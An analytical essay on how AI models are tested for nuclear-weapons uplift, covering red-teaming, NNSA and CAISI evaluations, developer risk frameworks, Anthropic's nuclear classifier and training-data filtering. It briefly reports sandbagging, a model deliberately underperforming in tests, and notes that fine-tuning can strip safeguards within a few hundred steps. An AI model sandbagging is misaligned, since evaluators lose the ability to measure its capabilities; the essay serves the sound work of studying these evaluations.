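Most of the evidence about AI and nuclear weapons comes from history, expert opinion and studies of other kinds of work. Tests of the models provide more direct evidence. AI companies and the US government have tested models for nuclear risk since 2024 but have published little. The published tests provide much more information about what models know than about what anyone could build with their help.

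### Three kinds of test

The cheapest test is a list of questions with known answers. A developer can run it automatically on every new model to track change, but the score can be misleading. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70 per cent. Real projects also require many judgements in sequence. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and nobody corrects it, it has less than an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. An experienced engineer would catch many mistakes that a novice would miss, so the same score can mean different things for different users.

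A list of questions is also the kind of test least like building a weapon. It covers only knowledge that someone has written down and that an examiner can grade. A perfect score would not make nuclear material, production plants or workshop skills any easier to obtain.

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model, as a malicious user might. They can ask follow-up questions, notice dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss, and judge whether a convincing answer is correct. But because they know what to ask, they may get more from a model than a novice would. Finding no dangerous answers is also weak reassurance about a popular model, which answers millions of questions. If testers make 300 independent attempts without getting a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

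A controlled trial, in which only some participants may use AI, comes closest to measuring uplift because it measures what people achieve rather than what information the model can reproduce. Nobody could run such a trial through to a finished weapon, so researchers would need substitute tasks, such as doing calculations for a civil reactor or machining an ordinary metal. The Nth Country Experiment at Livermore tested a whole design task, but it had no comparison group and took about three years. A similar trial with AI would finish long after the models it tested had gone out of date.

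All these tests depend on drawing out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for the most serious risks, calls for testing a version that almost never refuses requests, with the best available supporting software. Otherwise the test may measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do. OpenAI treats even a careful test as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find ways to improve the same model's performance. It is also studying "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than in real conditions.

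### OpenAI's o1

In December 2024 OpenAI published a system card for its o1 model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. This one covered nuclear weapons and radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop either, but said it had used no classified information, which limited what it could assess.

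Suppose a weapons project consists of 100 tasks, and a company can use public information to grade a model's work on only 70 of them. If the model succeeds at 40 of those 70, its total could be anywhere from 40 to 70. More testing on the same 70 tasks would not narrow that range. The other 30 tasks would not be a random sample, because governments try to classify the information that would help a proliferator most.

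But a model trained on public text probably does worse on those tasks than on the rest. OpenAI's conclusion was therefore plausible for a 2024 model, even though the company could not fully check it.

A company would also have trouble testing the hardest tasks legally. If its model produced a complete weapon design, the design might be classified from the start, as the Livermore physicists' design was, and the company's own staff would have no right to see it. If the model failed in a subtle way, the staff might not notice.

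Ratings that combine several kinds of weapon are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, rated the model "Medium" for combined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before the company added its protections. A model could get that rating for its biological capabilities alone, so the rating is not evidence of a medium nuclear capability.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

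Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has the classified information needed to check a model's answers, have red-teamed versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since April 2024 to see whether people could use them to develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which broke the story that November, reports that the pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed it was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

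These examiners could recognise correct answers that OpenAI's examiners could not, so their findings would be the best evidence available on what a model knows about weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share what it had learned with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

Anthropic published a longer account in 2025. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that staff could use without access to the underlying secrets, and Anthropic built software that flags worrying conversations. The account includes figures for how well the software works, but none for how much Claude could help a weapons programme. According to the account, the two organisations could not simply pool their information because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to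 protect its users' data.

Monitoring is a sensible precaution against later models, and Anthropic presents it that way, so the software's existence doesn't mean that Claude did alarmingly well on the tests. Anthropic unveiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, months before Axios reported that the pilot would allow the NNSA to test it, so that model's release doesn't mean that it passed.

Silence from the NNSA is just as hard to interpret. The agency has good reason to keep quiet if a model did well, since an announcement would advertise it to proliferators, but it also has reason to keep quiet if the model did badly, since describing the mistakes could help readers work out the right answers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could seriously help a weapons programme, and that the NNSA would publish nothing 95 per cent of the time if it could and 90 per cent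 of the time if it couldn't. Hearing nothing should raise that person's estimate only to about 21 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but silence is weak evidence about the model whenever the agency is about equally likely to stay silent in both cases.

### From one partnership to a testing system

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that aimed for broader testing than an agreement with one company allows. It gave the Department of Energy, working mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to try to develop a way to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk.

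Under the memorandum, the NNSA would be able to run classified and unclassified tests, using secret weapons data and intelligence about real threats. It would keep a set of automated tests up to date and have a way for human experts to question a model directly. The government would also work out the legal and technical arrangements for moving models securely to the testing site, including commercial models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This design combined the speed of question lists with the judgement of red-teamers, and it would not have required a company's staff to know any secrets. It did not call for controlled trials, so it would have measured models' capabilities better than their effect on people.

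The 120 days ended in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump replaced Biden. Axios had warned that nobody knew whether such testing partnerships would survive the change of government. Later in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations, so its partnership survived. But one continuing partnership does not show that the NNSA built the wider system, or that it can test any important model within days of getting it.

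A larger role in testing has since gone to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Examiners can therefore see what a model does when it isn't refusing and check its answers against secret information, which addresses two weaknesses of the earlier tests.

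CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total isn't limited to nuclear ones. Much of the urgency behind the agreements came from models' growing ability to find and exploit security flaws in software.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the framework for these reviews by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' September article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

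Thirty days is enough for question lists and a good deal of red-teaming, but much too short to test how a team works with a model over a long project. Because participation is voluntary and confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has examined. The public record does not show whether the government has tested every leading model for nuclear risk and found nothing serious, or has tested only a few, mostly for other dangers. The lack of bad news would be reassuring only in the first case.

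### How developers treat nuclear risk

A developer's own policy determines what happens after a worrying test result, and whether anyone runs the test at all. OpenAI reduced the formal status of nuclear risk in April 2025. Until then, it had rated this risk together with chemical, biological and radiological risk. In the new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI made biological and chemical capability a "tracked category", with fixed thresholds and required responses. It moved nuclear and radiological capability to the "research categories", which it is still learning how to assess.

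| | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Tracked category | Research category |
| What would cause concern | *High*: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. *Critical*: help for experts in creating a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that carries out the whole process without people | Enabling a radiological threat, or enabling or greatly speeding up the development of a nuclear one or access to it, without detection |
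| Comparison | For *High*, the tools available in 2021 | No particular set of tools |
| Response | *High*: strong safeguards before release. *Critical*: stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Strengthen safeguards and consider further steps, in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk usefully covers speeding up a programme as well as making one possible, and getting hold of a weapon as well as building one. Its wording about detection fits a secret programme, but may leave out a state that develops the option to build a weapon while working mostly in the open, as Iran did at its declared plants. AI could bring such a state much closer to a weapon even though everyone knew about its programme.

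OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A nuclear explosion would plainly be severe enough. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability. The harm must be immediate or impossible to put right, and it must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with earlier tools.

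OpenAI attributes the change mainly to the difficulty of measurement. It says that basic design information is public, but the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It adds that fissile material and specialised equipment are major physical barriers. Nuclear capability might also not count as net new, since ten states have built the bomb without frontier AI, including South Africa, which later gave it up. But the criterion depends partly on who causes the harm and at what cost, so a bomb built by a much weaker state, or much more cheaply, could still qualify.

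Physical barriers are a reason to expect less harm from a capable model. Secrecy keeps OpenAI from measuring the danger, but that difficulty is not evidence that the danger is small. OpenAI acknowledges this by continuing to research the subject and by training its models to refuse high-risk questions about weapons. It regularly tests those refusals, but the tests do not measure how much information a model could provide to someone who got past them.

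OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a similar gap. It lists nuclear attacks among the risks it covers and sorts models into three tiers. The lowest tier is for models that offer little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts. The upper two are defined by what a model could do with biological and chemical threats. Read literally, these definitions would exclude a model that could greatly speed up a nuclear programme but knew little biology or chemistry.

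According to the same document, when OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. OpenAI has no nuclear threshold, so it cannot apply this precaution to nuclear weapons. If it had one, the precaution might often apply, because OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons work. OpenAI could fairly reply that a threshold every model might have crossed would not help distinguish between models. Having government examiners assess the threshold would avoid this problem, since they can check whether a model's answers are correct.

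Cybersecurity is a tracked category in OpenAI's framework. On 1 September 2026, the company's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written the threshold beforehand, so the test result led to a known consequence, whereas a comparable advance in nuclear capability would first lead to a discussion.

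Nuclear capability seems to have still been a research category when Astra was announced. The announcement linked to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version and lists nuclear and radiological capability as a research category. That may change soon. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

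Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, even though the company has worked with the NNSA since 2024. The amount of testing a developer supports is therefore a poor guide to its formal commitments. Anthropic might still act on a serious nuclear result, but outsiders have no published threshold against which to judge its decision.

The *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, stated that the company does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and that existing efforts to stop the spread of weapons are strong enough for its models to pose a generally low risk. This argument has some merit, because inspections, export controls and guarded stores of material do not depend on the information a chatbot can provide. But it depends on these barriers holding as well against a proliferator with AI as they did against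 earlier ones, which a test could help to check. The barriers are also much weaker around weapon design than around fissile material, where they are strongest.

Since May 2026 CAISI has been able to test xAI's models, so the government may be filling the gap in nuclear testing. Companies could reasonably leave this work to people with security clearances, but they would then depend on what the examiners are free to tell them when deciding whether to release a model.

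The AI industry has paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. Lackner and Kara suggest that AI developers see little chance of progress without nuclear expertise and access to secrets. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed tests that use no classified information as possible future work. Its proposal concerned the security of nuclear sites and materials, so the tests would cover theft, which matters most for a terrorist group, but not help for a state that wants to build an enrichment plant.

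### A trial in biology

The nearest thing to a measurement of how much AI helps people with physical work comes from biology. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with ordinary internet access. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory work, the trial's main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

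Those percentages amount to four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group. One more success in the AI group would have made the results almost identical. By a standard approximation, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by almost four-fifths to AI nearly tripling it. The trial therefore found no sign of a large benefit on this outcome, but could not rule one out.

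A bigger trial would have narrowed the range. If 5 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. Trials of hard tasks need this many people because so few succeed, and anything resembling nuclear weapons work would be harder than the biology tasks. Researchers can run smaller trials by measuring partial progress, such as how many steps each person completes, but that is a less direct measure of the outcome they care about.

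The trial is most useful as a warning that high scores on knowledge tests don't translate directly into laboratory success. xAI reported that Grok 4, a model from the same summer as those in the trial, far exceeded human experts in its biology tests. Yet novices with models of that generation did not do much better in the trial than novices with a search engine. Grok 4 may not have been among the models they used. The novices may also not have known how to use the models well, but that is part of what a trial is meant to measure.

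The result transfers poorly to nuclear weapons. The novices worked individually, whereas a state uses large teams of trained engineers over many years. They had a laboratory and supplies, so the trial could not test the effect of lacking essential material, which is the main obstacle for a terrorist group seeking a bomb. Much useful biological knowledge is in open journals, while much weapons knowledge is classified and missing from a model's training data. The last two differences suggest that AI would help a novice even less with nuclear weapons than with biology.

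The difference in users, however, suggests that AI could be a real help to a state despite the null result for novices. Engineers are better placed to catch a model's mistakes, and a national programme involves a great deal of desk work that the trial left out. This would be consistent with Bajema and Zarka's view that AI mainly helps experts. A trial could settle the matter by recruiting engineers from a country without a nuclear industry and giving them civil tasks of similar difficulty, such as finding out why a rotating machine keeps failing. The results would apply to the kind of state that could plausibly gain the most from AI.

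### Missing baselines and results that age

Even an examiner with access to all the relevant classified information needs a baseline to compare a model with. If Claude answered 80 per cent of a classified question list correctly, that would suggest a large advantage over a good engineer with a library who would get 30 per cent, but only a small one if the engineer would get 75. OpenAI's biological threshold at least specifies a baseline, the tools available in 2021. No single set of tools would be a suitable baseline for nuclear work, because programmes differ in the help they can get.

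Test results also depend on the date used as the baseline. Suppose each new model lets a team work 10 per cent faster than the one before. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would find a small change every time and could approve ten releases in a row without concern, even though by the tenth the team would be working about 2.6 times as fast as at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as 2021, shows this cumulative increase. However, that comparison also includes help that older models already provide to anyone, so a developer deciding on a release needs both figures.

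Results also go out of date quickly. The only models Axios named in the NNSA's tests were from 2024, as was o1, and the novices in the biology trial used models from mid-2025. Frontier models in late 2026 are much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks, so reassuring results for o1 and poor results from novices using older models may not apply to them. But the newer models' high general scores do not show whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

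A model can become more useful after its developer has finished training it, for example if someone connects it to better simulation software or gives it records from a real plant. A test on the day of release would miss these gains. This matters most for states, since a government can supply private data that no tester had. The NNSA could in principle give a model realistic plant records and measure the difference, but the result would apply only to those records.

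Examiners could reduce some of this ignorance by publishing the size of an effect without publishing the task. For instance, they could report how much faster engineers without weapons experience completed a set of unclassified problems with a model than with a search engine and standard software. Repeating the test each year on the same problems with new participants would show a trend, which single tests of single models cannot do. Governments would still have to keep the weapon-specific tests secret. But most of the labour in a weapons programme goes into the plants that produce fissile material, and many of the skills needed there are ordinary industrial ones that researchers can test openly.

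## Model safeguards, open weights and who can get the help

A model that could help a nuclear programme helps only people who can get it to do so. With a closed model such as Claude, users send their questions to the developer's computers, so the developer can train the model to refuse, monitor conversations and close accounts. Developers cannot control an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it.

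A terrorist group with little money and no AI specialists would probably start with ordinary commercial chatbots. A state can hire engineers to adapt an open-weight model and give it the state's own technical records, or spend much more to train its own. A state hiding its programme would also have reason to avoid closed models, even if they answered every question, because its questions would leave a record with a foreign company.

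Developers have designed their safeguards mainly to guard against small groups. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it required stronger protections for models that could significantly help people with "basic STEM backgrounds", meaning some training in science or engineering, to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories to spot conversations about developing nuclear weapons. A classifier sorts content into categories, as an email spam filter does. This one has to separate weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine and policy, which involve much of the same physics. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that companies can struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to learn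 to build a bomb.

Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's list of warning signs. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested it on more than 300 synthetic prompts instead of real conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked the classifier's classifications, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

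Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. The company then ran it on an unspecified percentage of Claude's real traffic, where it flagged some harmless conversations after events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news.

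The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a better test than synthetic prompts, but the red-teamers were asking deliberately alarming questions, and someone with a real weapons project would have more reason to be discreet.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

A classifier that is 96 per cent accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if concerning conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, and that the classifier correctly labels 96 per cent of both concerning and harmless conversations. Out of a million conversations, 100 are concerning, and the classifier flags 96 of them. It also flags 4 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 40,000, so only about one alarm in 420 is real.

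Anthropic's reported result is much better than this. All the errors in its test were missed warnings, so every alarm in the test was real. But the test was too small to show that the classifier's false-alarm rate is zero. The published figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning, since missing 5.2 per cent of those produced an error rate of 3.8 per cent for the whole set. If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of harmless prompts would have a one in 20 chance of getting all 81 right, so the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate almost as high as the one in the example.

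Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a million conversations would produce about 100 false alarms alongside 95 real ones.

The second review could make up for a fairly high false-alarm rate. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms in the first example and kept 90 per cent of the real alarms, about 400 false alarms and 86 real ones would remain, few enough for people to check. Anthropic has given no figures for how well the review works, or for the classifier's error rates on real traffic.

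### Does Claude know anything worth guarding?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "security theater", according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, Anthropic's classifier has nothing to protect.

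Anthropic's reasons for building the classifier partly address her point. The company describes it as preparation for more capable models, and says the risks are hard for a private company to assess alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive. On this view, it makes sense to build the monitoring before anyone knows that a model is dangerous. Doing so has little downside if harmless users rarely notice it.

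Khlaaf's argument is strongest for weapon design, where the most valuable answers are classified. A state building a plant would also need much help that involves no secrets, such as finding faults in industrial machinery. A classifier that detects talk of weapons is poorly suited to stopping this help, because staff at thousands of ordinary factories ask the same questions. It is best suited to catching novices who ask openly about bombs, who are also the least likely to succeed.

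### Filtering the training data

Refusals and classifiers control what users can get from a model. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, which the developer cannot monitor after release.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model was trained on the full set of documents. For others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a second program in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless.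 The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing a list of options. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps, and can wear off even when someone retrains the model for a harmless purpose.

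The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it with the question. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with other safeguards, but no combination withstood every attack. But they note that a user who can find the information and give it to the model already has it, which limits how much the model adds.

The researchers tested filtering only with multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless biology, as a proxy for the dangerous kind, and it is uncertain whether the result would apply to nuclear weapons. They suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Some weapon physics may fit that description, but the chemistry, metallurgy and process engineering of a nuclear plant are spread throughout ordinary technical literature, and a model without them would be of little use to industry. The effect in biology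 could be measured with a public set of expert-written questions, but a convincing nuclear version might have to be secret.

Filtering training data would probably hinder small groups more than states. O'Brien and colleagues think the hardest part of undoing it is getting good data, since extra computing time is cheap. The biology documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create. A terrorist group might lack the experts to assemble a nuclear equivalent, but a state with a nuclear industry already employs such experts and has records that were never in the public training data.

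### Four months behind

A proliferator that cannot use the best closed model can use a slightly worse open-weight one. In May 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures this gap with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.

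The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it roughly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly. The gap also varies by skill. When Epoch tested how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. That skill is closer to workshop help than mathematics is, but still far from precision manufacture.

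A delay of four or eight months matters little to a programme that takes most of a decade. The uplift from a closed model should also be measured against the other tools a team could use, including open-weight models. Suppose a task takes a team 100 days without AI, 50 with an open-weight model and 45 with a closed one. Keeping the team away from the closed model delays it by five days, not 55. Safeguards on closed models would matter more if the newest one had an important ability that earlier ones lacked, because they would give governments a few months to prepare before the ability became freely available.

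States can also train their own models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computing power that GPT-5 did, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. A state would still need many advanced chips and people who know how to train large models. Adapting a published model is much cheaper, so a state seeking nuclear weapons would have little reason to build its own general model unless other countries stopped publishing theirs.

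### Controls on weights

Allison and Herzog want export control agreements to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation. They name the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology. They also suggest building safeguards into the technology, such as watermarks in AI outputs or records in manufacturing equipment that inspectors can audit.

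Allison and Herzog put more hope in such controls than in better detection if AI progress is fast. Their model supports the claim that detection may not be enough, but it cannot estimate how well controls on weights would work, so it does not show that controls would do better.

Such controls face practical objections. A centrifuge part has to cross a border, but model weights are files that people can copy almost for free. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so the controls could apply only to future models. China, where several leading open-weight developers are based, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Open-weight models also let independent researchers study AI and prevent control of it from concentrating in a few companies, and a ban would remove these benefits for everyone in order to slow a small number of programmes.

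The organisers of the April 2026 Asilomar conference took a broader approach, setting out seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under these principles, AI should protect human survival and strengthen nonproliferation, and people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI used for monitoring should also meet high standards of evidence, and governments should protect it from proliferators who might use it to learn how to avoid detection. The other principles concern international inclusion, disinformation and attacks on facilities, and the duties of AI developers.

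The principle on developers bears most directly on access. Under this principle, companies should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they make proliferation easier, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. It also calls for companies' legal and financial obligations to reflect the priority of preventing extinction. The principles do not mention open-weight models or specify which capabilities should stop a release. The organisers wrote them based on the participants' discussions, but the participants did not sign them as an agreement.

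Herzog and colleagues write that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. They propose a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which capabilities need limits. The forum could supply the detail that the principles lack, but it would have little influence over a developer that declined to join.

### Secrecy law

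American law already restricts some of what a model may reveal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Such information is "born secret", as the Livermore physicists' design was, even if its creator has never seen a classified document.

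In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked this out from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after other publications printed similar material, and the magazine published the article.

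Morland's article weakens Khlaaf's objection that a model without secrets in its training data has none to reveal. Like Morland, a model could in principle combine public facts into something the government considers secret. But officials' alarm at a text does not prove that anyone could build a weapon from it.

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, think the Atomic Energy Act could well apply to AI. With a closed model, perhaps only a particular answer would be secret, because the developer can filter what the model produces. With an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be secret if users could retrieve nuclear information from them. The government might be able to block a release, because it can seek an injunction against anyone who is about to break the law. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and give smaller developers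 a way to have their models checked, since only the largest companies can rely on informal talks with officials.

The act could be a strong tool against an American company about to publish a dangerous model, but it would do much less about a model from a Chinese company, which anyone could download from a server outside the United States.

### Guarding the material instead

Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps in building a weapon. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who wrote a bomb design paper in 1976, similarly wanted to show the government that it needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

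If a group must succeed at several independent steps, halving its chance of getting nuclear material reduces its overall chance of success by exactly as much as halving its chance of producing a design. The case for guarding material is that it is more dependable than secrecy. It works whichever model a group has used, and a government can strengthen it at any time, whereas secrecy can fail permanently after a single leak.

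Guarding nuclear material does little to stop a state that makes its own. The physical controls on such a state are inspections and limits on equipment exports, which a determined state with capable engineers may eventually evade. Berke and colleagues want governments to pair any limits on dangerous AI capabilities with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. For a state that seeks the bomb because it fears an attack, that could mean a credible security guarantee, which would remain useful even if every model were free to download.
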